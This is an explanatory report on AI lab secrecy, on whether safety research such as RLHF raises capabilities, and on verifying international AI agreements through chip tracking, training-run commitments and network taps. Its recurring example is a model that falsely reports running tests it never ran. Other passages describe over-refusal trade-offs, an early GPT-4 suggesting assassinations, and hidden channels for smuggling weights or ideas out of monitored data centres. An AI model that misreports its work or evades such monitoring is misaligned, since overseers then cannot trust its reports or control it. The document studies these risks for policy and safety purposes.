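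Some of the withheld papers would have revealed little about how to build a better model. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A weakness in a competitor's model can be a safety finding that the competitor would presumably want to know about. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, a few months later, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its safety commitments because its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came late.

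In 2023 OpenAI cited competition and safety when it declined to publish GPT-4's size, training data and training method. In 2024 it cited competitive advantage, among other reasons, for hiding o1's full written reasoning from users. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on it, but it also deprives outsiders of some of the best evidence of whether a model is cheating. OpenAI still publishes some research on its own training, such as its measure of the extent to which a model does whatever its grader rewards.

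How long a company waits to publish can matter as much as whether it publishes. A six-month delay is about twice the lag that Raschka measured for the best open model in December 2026. Delaying a method that makes models more capable by that long would protect the company's whole lead over open models, but if the company delayed a warning about the grader fault, other developers would probably have trained and released models as capable as the faulty one before they heard about the problem.

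## Can safety knowledge be separated from capability knowledge?

How long a developer should keep a safety finding to itself depends on how much the finding would help somebody build a stronger model. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call one version of this worry the "relative progress problem". They want safeguards to advance faster than dangerous capabilities, and warn that some alignment work advances capabilities more than safeguards. A model that does what its developer intends is more useful, so it brings in more money to train its successor and gives more help to the engineers building that successor. Safety funding can also pay for capabilities work, because researchers can often describe the same project as either safety or capabilities research. Guest and colleagues think this is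 especially likely when a large programme has a vague remit, and worry about some early proposals for a "CERN for AI safety".

### Four ways safety work raises capabilities

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more usable. After its initial training, a language model can continue a text plausibly but often doesn't answer the question. Developers typically use RLHF to correct this in three steps:

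1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of a new set of requests, and people rank them. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer.
3. The first model answers many more requests and the reward model scores the answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, with a penalty if the model drifts too far from where it was after step 1.

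In step 2, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's actual choices, using the formula

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, while an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has a chance of about 88 per cent.

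OpenAI used these steps to make InstructGPT. Its human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, calls the later launch of ChatGPT one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI, because it drew billions of dollars into the field. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if the company had only trained it to imitate good conversations, as in step 1. The essay cites the InstructGPT result as evidence against his view. But InstructGPT had gone through all three steps and the original GPT-3 through none, so the comparison can't show how much the last two steps added.

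RLHF can also teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but its effect depends on which answers people reward. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible and only then to make it harmless. The first stage made the model more dangerous as well as more useful. When a tester of this early version pretended to be an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them.

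A safeguard can increase a model's use even if it adds nothing to the model's abilities. Casper and Mindermann report that safety and risk have become a leading bottleneck to adopting AI, especially agents. A company that could show its agent wouldn't delete a customer's files would probably sell more agents.

Other safety work supplies a training signal, a score that determines which outputs training favours. RLHF's reward model is one example. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways to supervise models on tasks that people cannot check unaided. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed "AI safety via debate", in which two AI systems argue and a judge picks the winner. Guest and colleagues note that the proposal also described how debate could improve accuracy at classifying images. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) observe that people increasingly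 use "scalable oversight" for work that gives a model feedback on its reasoning process and makes it better at mathematics.

Step-by-step prompting draws out ability that a model already has. A language model generates its answer piece by piece, basing each piece on the text so far, so writing out the working gives it intermediate results to build on. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, and one OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent with no change to its weights. Kojima's group was not doing safety research, so this is not a pure case of a capability externality, although evaluators use such instructions too. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of reasoning by default. Tillman (2026), in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, thinks this has probably sped up progress in general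 capabilities.

Interpretability research can help capabilities by explaining why a design works. In 2023 Michael Poli and colleagues wrote that their work on helping models handle longer texts "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability research. Guest and colleagues cite this case but would be surprised if such accidental insights were a major effect of alignment work. Many people are already trying to build stronger models, so an occasional contribution from safety research may not add much.

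*What just happened?*, by contrast, argues that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. One of its examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could search the web. Some researchers considered it an alignment project because a model that looks things up might be more honest, but it became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Another example is OpenAI's push for larger models. Amodei, who worked there at the time, justified it partly by saying that alignment research needed models strong enough to discuss human values.

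Christiano defended some of this work by arguing that avoiding RLHF would only postpone progress, and that people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly. The essay argues in response that progress takes time and builds on itself, so an early advance usually leads to more. Both arguments are hard to test because they concern a history that didn't happen. The essay's examples are good evidence that researchers' labels for their own work are unreliable, but weaker evidence that no safety finding can be separated from capabilities, because they come from companies that were also trying to build the strongest models.

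### The "Safetywashing" study

Ren and colleagues tried to replace such arguments with measurement. They call presenting an improvement in capabilities as an improvement in safety "safetywashing". For example, a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher score on a safety benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. They wanted to know which safety benchmark scores would rise anyway as models became more capable.

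They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the benchmarks to have the same average and spread. They then used a technique called principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that best captured the differences between the models. The capabilities score of model *i* is

$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}$$

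where *B* is the model's rescaled score on benchmark *j* and *w* is the benchmark's weight. This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two orders. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the orders are identical, zero that they are unrelated, and −100 per cent that one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between two capability benchmarks averaged 67.5 per cent, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation to the capabilities score was measuring much the same thing. The researchers counted any correlation below 40 per cent as low.

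| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers people would like | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers graduate-level science questions, for oversight experiments | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
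| Resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoids harming others in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities. Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics rose with capabilities, but scores on tests of how it behaves did not. Ren and colleagues warn against treating even this pattern as a general rule, because they found it hard to predict the results by reasoning alone.

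The large negative figures show that safety and capabilities are related. More capable models knew more about weapons and flattered users more, so these problems would get worse unless somebody worked on them. Ren and colleagues think safety researchers should concentrate on these problems rather than those that larger models will probably solve anyway.

Sometimes the result depended entirely on how they measured a property. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, adds two terms:

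$$\text{Brier score} = E[(p - c)^2] + E[p(1 - p)]$$

Here *c* is the model's confidence and *p* is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. A lower score is better. Suppose one model is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time, and another is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But the second term is 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.09 for the stronger one, so the stronger model gets a better Brier score only because it answers more questions correctly. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure based on the first term alone.

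### What a correlation cannot show

These correlations compare finished models, so they are weak evidence of what a research method does. More capable models score higher on truthfulness, but a method that taught a model to admit ignorance might make it more truthful without making it more capable. Resistance to jailbreaks was only weakly correlated with capabilities, yet a training method invented to improve it might also make a model better at other things. Correlations can also come from a common cause. A rich company can afford both a larger model and more safety training, even if neither helps the other.

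For a better test, a developer could train two copies of a model with the same computing power, use the safety method on only one, and compare their safety and capabilities afterwards. Ren and colleagues discuss the norm of comparing safety methods on the same model, but say that researchers have often dropped such norms once a benchmark became popular, which is a good reason not to rely on the norm to prevent misleading advertising. But for a company deciding whether to share a method, the experiment would be much more informative than a correlation across other companies' models.

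Even an experiment would miss some externalities, because an interpretability finding may improve nothing until somebody uses it in a new design, as Poli's group did. The study leaves out interpretability because the field had no well-established benchmarks. Average scores can also hide the cases that matter most for safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when a model scores 99.9 per cent, the 0.1 per cent of failures are more informative, because a claim of safety has to rule them out.

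### Later tests of the idea

More recent studies also find that many safety scores track capabilities, but show how easily the figures change. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models acting as agents tend to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability (1 would be perfect). It measured capability by ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had treated the same site, under an earlier name, as a test of alignment.

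Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later excluded as uninformative or unreliable. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another. More capable models tended to do worse on the tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that sounded dangerous, and capability tests did not capture this trade-off.

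Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, ranked models more similarly than two benchmarks on the same concept. In a statistical model that included both factors, the effect of format was about twice as large. Shared format could explain some of the earlier correlations, since several of the safety tests that tracked capabilities, including TruthfulQA, were multiple-choice tests like many capability benchmarks. It can't explain all of them, because MT-Bench uses free-form answers that another model grades, and it tracked capabilities almost as closely as TruthfulQA did.

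Results also depend on which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of agents on up to 22 models. With seven models, there seemed to be a clear trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and avoiding harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

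The scoring rule made a similar difference. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can judge the safety of an agent's recorded actions, the correlation with general knowledge was +0.71 when the score counted both safe and unsafe records, but +0.16 when it counted only the safe ones. Ren and colleagues used more models than this, and correlations above 80 per cent are unlikely to be chance. Their middling correlations warrant more caution, especially for today's models, which are far more capable than the ones they tested.

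### Sorting research by its side effects

Guest and colleagues think public funders should favour research that reduces large-scale risks the most for each gain in AI's usefulness, because companies already pay for usefulness. Their candidates include detecting unusual behaviour, discouraging AI systems from seeking power, and studying "model organisms", small models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. Some reviewers of the paper disagreed with the examples, so Guest and colleagues recommend asking outside experts and having critics challenge each project's claim to reduce risk.

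In IAPS's *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 experts rated parts of a list of 105 research areas for importance and tractability, but not for how much each area might advance capabilities. The ranking could therefore favour areas that would also advance capabilities considerably. Eight of the top ten areas were about preparing society for sudden advances in harmful capabilities, and six of those eight were about better tests for dangerous capabilities. The highest-ranked area was forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow. Such forecasts would also be very useful to a developer deciding what to train next.

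Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations harder for rivals to share than verification or written protocols, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest. Both can be right, because agreeing on what to test for reveals much less than sharing a technique for drawing out a capability.

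A finding can also make misuse easier without making a model more capable. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a technique for controlling a model precisely would help a malicious owner as well as a responsible one. It proposes that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of this danger. Researchers could easily add a similar paragraph on capabilities, though they would be judging their own work. The paragraph would also come too late for results that institutes exchange before publication. Thurnherr thinks that sharing preliminary safety research could build trust and avoid duplicated work, but could sometimes leak capabilities research if nobody examined it carefully first.

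### The grader fault and the sorting test

A company could sort its findings by asking who can use each one and what they could do with it. For the grader fault, in which training teaches a model to report tests it never ran, the answers differ for the warning, the detection test and the repaired training method.

| Finding | A developer with the same fault | A follower that hasn't tried this kind of training | Customers and outside testers |
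|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Can look for the fault at once | Learns that the training step exists and can go wrong | Know not to trust the model's reports |
| Detection test | Can measure the fault and check its own repair | Can use the test if it adopts the step | Can test any model whose action log they can see |
| Repaired training method | Saves the work of designing a repair, and may get a better programmer | Gets the whole training step in working order | Benefit only if a developer uses it |

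The warning passes the sorting test easily, but the repaired method does badly because the companies furthest behind would gain the most from it.

The detection test is harder to classify because it could also become a training signal. A developer could reward the model whenever its report matched the log of its actions, which would make the reports more honest. It might also make the model a better programmer, because the model could no longer earn a high score by misreporting what it did.

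The company could measure this before sharing anything. Suppose it trains one copy of the model with the old grader and another with the repaired grader, using the same computing power, and false reports fall from 20 per cent of jobs to 2 per cent. If both copies complete 60 per cent of the jobs correctly, the repair has made the model more honest with no measurable gain in programming. If the first copy completes 60 per cent and the second 66 per cent, the capability externality is 6 percentage points, at least on this kind of task.

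That experiment measures what the repair does for the company that discovered it. A follower's gain could be quite different, which is why advancing the global frontier and helping a rival catch up are separate risks. Suppose the company's best model scores 100 on some scale of capabilities and the follower's scores 90. The repair raises the company's score to 102. The follower's score might then change as follows:

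| What the company shares | Company's score | Follower's score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 102 | 90 | 12 |
| The detection test | 102 | 91 | 11 |
| The repaired training method | 102 | 97 | 5 |

The frontier moves to 102 even if the company shares nothing. Sharing changes only the follower's score, unless another developer combines the method with its own work and overtakes the company. Secrecy can therefore protect the company's lead, but it can't undo the advance. Bucknall and colleagues note that people who fear such an advance may have a reason not to do the research at all, even alone.

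## Can states check each other's AI claims without exposing secrets?

A check thorough enough to catch a rival cheating on an AI agreement may also expose the rival's secrets. Weapons inspectors face the same problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this trade-off between transparency and security the main obstacle to arms control.

In their account, an agreement has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must make cheating too risky for the inspected state to try, and it must not give the other side so much useful information that the inspected state would be safer without the agreement. If every inspection thorough enough to meet the first condition fails the second, the states will keep arming even though both would save money by stopping.

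Coe and Vaynman first consider an agreement without inspections, in which one state relies on spies and satellites to tell whether the other is secretly arming. Such an agreement can work only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \delta\lambda G - k$$

The left side is the loss a state expects from cheating. *S* is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race, which the first state can offer as a reward for compliance. The bracket is the chance that cheating is revealed in a given period, either because the secret effort succeeds (probability λ) or because the other state detects it first (probability τ). On the right, *G* is the gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. If *S* is 10, *G* is 20, *k* is 1 and λ is 20 per cent, then τ must be at least about 12.5 per cent. If spies and satellites would detect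 only 5 per cent of attempts, the states need inspections, which may also reveal targets for bombing.

Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War even though, according to Coe and Vaynman, it had nothing to hide. It feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the most successful arms limits covered large warships, which navies could count by espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons each side could monitor on its own.

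A large data centre is probably about as hard to hide as a warship, but satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore expect spying to reveal the broad outline of a state's AI programme but not the details of its computations. Checking those details requires the inspected state's cooperation.

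Researchers have proposed many ways for states to check each other's AI claims without exposing secrets. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI agreements and notes that a single source can list up to a hundred measures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four claims that a state would have to prove.

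| What the state has to show | Main methods | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| It has no hidden data centres | Tracking chips, intelligence, whistleblowers | What the known chips are doing |
| Its declared training run happened as described | Commitments, re-running samples | Whether the same chips also did other work |
| Its known chips did nothing else | Network taps, power meters | Whether there are other chips |
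| Its model has the properties the rules require | Tests on trusted chips, zero-knowledge proofs | Whether the rules make anyone safer |

### Counting and locating chips

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory, then visit random samples of chips throughout their working lives to confirm that they are where their owners say. This would show how much computing power a state has and where it is.

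*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, shows how strict such a system might be. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, or their equivalent outside a monitored facility.

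If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an unmonitored site with 16 chips could complete a run of 10²² operations, which is supposed to need approval, in only 18 days. It would need about five years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, but a hundred such sites working together without losing speed could do so in 18 days, using chips worth about $50 million. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that small data centres will need checks too.

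Chip accounting reveals the location and size of data centres, which companies often announce but armed forces may want to hide. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the military moved them to an undisclosed place. Chip accounting mostly requires the time of inspectors and analysts, and the basic tools already exist.

The hard part is finding the chips already in use. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023, according to an estimate cited by Baker and colleagues, and smugglers have taken some restricted chips to China. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, offers a more hopeful estimate. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, it puts about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power in large data centres that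 states could declare. Even 1 per cent of several million chips is tens of thousands, though most of those are presumably scattered among small owners.

### A record that nobody can rewrite

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips did. Yonadav Shavit set out an influential plan for this in 2023. Software on the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the developer would keep enough information to explain how training had produced each snapshot, and inspectors would track chips so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. Later proposals mostly follow the same sequence:

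1. The developer divides the training run into short segments. For each one, it feeds the starting weights, the data, the code and the settings into a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string.
2. The developer gives the strings to the inspector and keeps the files. The strings are commitments. Changing a single digit in a file would give a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the first one's string.
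3. The inspector later picks some segments at random, and the developer has to produce the files for them. If their hashes match the commitments, the developer hasn't altered them since.
4. A machine that both sides trust re-runs each chosen segment from its starting weights and compares the result with the next snapshot.

The strings reveal little beyond the number of segments and when the developer recorded them. They also cost almost nothing to make, and internet security has relied on hash functions for decades. Storing the snapshots costs more. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so 10,000 snapshots would fill 20 petabytes. The additional data needed to restart training could multiply that several times, but a company with the money to train such a model can afford the storage.

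A commitment shows that a record hasn't changed, but the record may have been false from the start. In 2023 Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud published ways to catch forged training records. In one, the developer commits in advance to the number that determines training's random choices, so it can't later pick choices that suit its story. Another works because a model temporarily fits data it has just seen better than other data. If a snapshot shows no such effect for the data that supposedly came just before it, the record is suspect. The researchers' tests caught every known attack on an earlier scheme of this kind. Baker and colleagues still count detecting fake code and data among the main unsolved problems, because a state could design better forgeries.

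### How many segments to re-run

Re-running the whole of training would double its cost, so inspectors would take samples. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the inspector re-runs *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - (1 - f)^k$$

If 1 per cent of the segments are false, 300 random re-runs have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). That chance doesn't depend on the length of the run. In a run of 100,000 segments, 300 re-runs would repeat 0.3 per cent of the work. Reaching the same chance would take 29 re-runs if the developer had falsified a tenth of the segments, and about 3,000 if it had falsified a thousandth.

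The formula assumes that the developer commits to the whole record before learning which segments the inspector will choose, and that the inspector chooses each one independently and at random. Two states that distrust each other can make the random choice together. Each commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers, and the combination determines the segments, so neither state can control which ones are chosen.

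The formula also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If forgeries are good enough to pass half the time, the chance of a catch after 300 re-runs drops from 95 to about 78 per cent.

The developer won't send its weights to a rival's laboratory, so the re-runs need another site. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the states build and guard together. Baker and colleagues describe a smaller cluster in which the inspecting side supplies and operates the chips, while the inspected side controls the room, searches people on their way out and limits what information leaves. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes running the same check on two sets of chips, one supplied and trusted by each side, and comparing the answers.

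If only a yes or no for each segment leaves the room, 300 re-runs reveal at most 300 bits of information, while the weights of the trillion-weight model contain 16 trillion bits. Weapons inspections usually can't limit disclosure nearly this tightly, but 300 well-chosen questions could still reveal a lot about how a company trains its models. The states therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the number of answers.

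These methods could also help verify promises about safety. Suppose a developer has found the grader fault, in which training rewards a model for reporting tests it never ran, and promises other states to use only graders that read a log of the model's actions. The sealed machine could re-run samples of the training, confirm that the grader read the log each time, and report only that. The developer would keep its tasks and scoring formula secret. The check would not show that the repaired grader works, which would have to be tested separately.

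### Why two honest runs can differ

A re-run can give a slightly different result even when nobody has cheated, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then the 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they split each large sum among many small processors, and the order in which they combine the parts can change with timing, software or the type of chip. In training, each step starts from the result of the last, so a tiny difference can grow.

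Short segments help because differences have less time to build up. A developer can also force its chips to add in a fixed order, though this usually slows them down. Otherwise inspectors have to accept results that match only approximately, which leaves some room for cheating and can still lead to false alarms. If one honestly reported segment in a thousand falls outside the permitted range, inspectors who re-run 300 such segments have a 26 per cent chance of wrongly flagging at least one. They would need to repeat any suspicious segment before accusing the developer.

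Re-running a computation on identical hardware can show quite precisely how a result was produced. But as Cankaya points out in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, the inspector then depends on the developer's own technology to catch the developer's lies. The suggested solution is to isolate a copy of the developer's system and add a second machine, controlled by the inspector, to do a looser check.

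### Work that nobody declared

Sampling can't find computers that a state has left out of its declaration, because every sample comes from the declared work. An inspector could re-run every segment in the log and find it accurate while the state trained a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre.

Baker and colleagues propose looking for hidden sites partly through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, none of which needs new technology. By the sampling formula, if 300 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is again 95 per cent. But a state can choose loyal staff and threaten the rest, so the real chances are neither independent nor easy to estimate.

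Undeclared work can also take place on declared chips. A developer might honestly log every segment of a permitted run but leave out another run on the same machines. The most direct evidence would be a record of everything the chips do, kept and signed by the chips themselves using security features related to those in secure enclaves. But those features have a poor history. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024, and designers can rarely repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A state would also have trouble proving that its rival's chips contain nothing extra, because inspecting the whole structure of an advanced chip destroys it.

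Separate devices avoid much of this. A power meter outside the chips can show that a data centre used more electricity than its declared work needed. If the declared work accounts for only 90 per cent of the power, the rest could have gone to a secret run or been lost to inefficiency, and researchers are still working on how to tell the two apart. Power readings reveal much less than the data itself, but they could still give a rival clues about how efficiently a company trains its models.

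### Limiting and watching the wires

Chips that train a large model together must exchange results constantly, so an agreement could allow fast links only within small groups of chips. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups couldn't easily train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the wiring but not the data. However, the limit would also stop permitted training, and it would become weaker as developers find ways to train with less communication.

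The other option is to leave the connections alone and monitor them. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a tap that records when each message passed, its address details and a hash of its contents. The developer stores the contents and has to produce them if the inspector asks. The inspector can use these records to check whether the declared work accounts for all the traffic, but can't read the messages from the hashes alone.

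Cankaya estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01 per cent to the data centre's upfront cost. Taps on the much heavier traffic inside it would add roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent and would probably have to record only random samples. Much of the equipment already exists. Fast programmable chips tap the networks of automated stock traders, and simple splitters can copy the light in an optical fibre. Copper cables, which link chips over short distances, are harder to tap, and suitable taps would take at least a year to reach production.

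A state determined to cheat could hide messages in permitted traffic, for instance in the timing of data packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that removes such hidden channels and records a hash of all data entering or leaving the cluster.

A paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, instead measures how much information a cheat could smuggle out. The inspector picks random outputs and checks how well the declared computation predicts them. Whatever it can't predict might contain a hidden message. Suppose a data centre produces a million tokens (pieces of words) a second and 0.1 bits of each remain unexplained. A cheat could then send out at most 100,000 bits a second. At that rate, extracting the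 trillion-weight model would take about five years, but a page of notes on a new training method would take less than a second. Such a limit could stop a cheat from smuggling out a secretly trained model, but not the most valuable ideas of an AI system doing secret research in the data centre.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a sealed room. The developer translates a computation into a large set of equations that hold only if every step is correct. It then produces a short proof that it has values satisfying all the equations, without revealing those values. The proof has to pass random checks, which a false claim would almost certainly fail. An inspector might learn that the model with a certain commitment scored below 20 per cent on a test of knowledge about biological weapons, and nothing else about the model.

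In this respect the method satisfies both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions almost perfectly. A less obvious weakness is that the developer has to see the test to make the proof. It can't change a model it has already committed to, but it can prepare its next one for the same questions. In a sealed cluster, by contrast, neither side has to see the other's data. A proof about declared work also gives no information about undeclared work.

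The bigger obstacle to zero-knowledge proofs is the computing time they require. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported proving a 13-billion-weight language model's complete calculation of an output in under 15 minutes. The ordinary calculation takes a small fraction of that time, and training repeats similar calculations an enormous number of times. Researchers are now designing systems that prove only randomly chosen steps, beginning with the simplest kind of large training run. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a future replacement for re-running calculations, if the proofs become practical.

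### Prototypes, people and money

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates the field to a 2020 paper that appeared a month before GPT-3. Most of the work since then has been theoretical, but two companies are now building equipment. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is assembling a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring devices to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. The most informative figure from such a test would be the share of attempted cheats that the monitors miss.

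Agreement on what to build is also recent. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley where participants mostly agreed on a minimum working system, after years in which nobody had settled what to do next or who should do it. Cankaya's working paper followed in June 2026. Progress since then looks patchy. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, Amodo listed 17 pieces of engineering its approach needs and rated only four as active.

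IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) reported in 2026 that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. Non-profits such as MIRI and RAND, universities such as Oxford and a few small companies do much of the work, with some government money. No organisation is responsible for ensuring the technology is ready if states need it. IFP proposes giving that job to a consortium led jointly by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the industry. Philanthropists would pay for prizes, and two US agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would start research programmes.

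The cost of equipment is a serious problem for a field this small. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. IFP thinks an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. It also quotes RAND's estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a small, highly secure data centre, a rough guide to what a protected site for re-running might cost. In one of the competitions IFP proposes, teams would run real AI work on small clusters, make mock agreements with one another and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching a cheat.

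Estimates for a full system are much higher but still small compared with spending on AI. Rodriguez and Cox report the AI Futures Project's estimate that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that the system would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. That range overlaps with Cankaya's figure for internal taps. Neither estimate comes from a working system at full scale, so both could be badly wrong.

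Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take years to spread. They rate possible agreements by whether states could verify them now and after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
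| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States can't yet check each other's claims about data centres without unacceptable intrusion. Today, they could shut data centres down or fill them with inspectors. IFP warns that without better technology, an agreement to "pace" AI could in practice mean stopping it.

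### What rivals could build in the open

Rival states could develop many of these parts together, much as American and Soviet scientists once jointly measured nuclear tests. The best candidates are the designs for taps and meters, the software that makes commitments, and the rules for deciding when two runs are close enough. None of these would help anyone train a better model. Baker and colleagues want monitoring devices to be as simple as possible, open-source and identical for every country, so that each side can take apart randomly chosen devices.

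Other parts have to stay private. Harack and colleagues recommend open infrastructure but secret test content, because a developer that knows every question can train its model to pass. States will also protect their intelligence sources and the keys that their devices use to sign records. It is less clear whether the analysis of power use should stay private, since a precise model of how efficiently a chip should perform might help a developer use its chips better.

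Cankaya's design makes it harder for one side to sabotage a jointly built system, because each state uses processors it trusts and the two states compare results. The only parts both sides need to trust are simple ones, such as optical splitters. If the results differ, both states know something is wrong. They may still argue about whose processors produced the false result, which is a reason to rehearse such disputes on test clusters before an agreement depends on the system.

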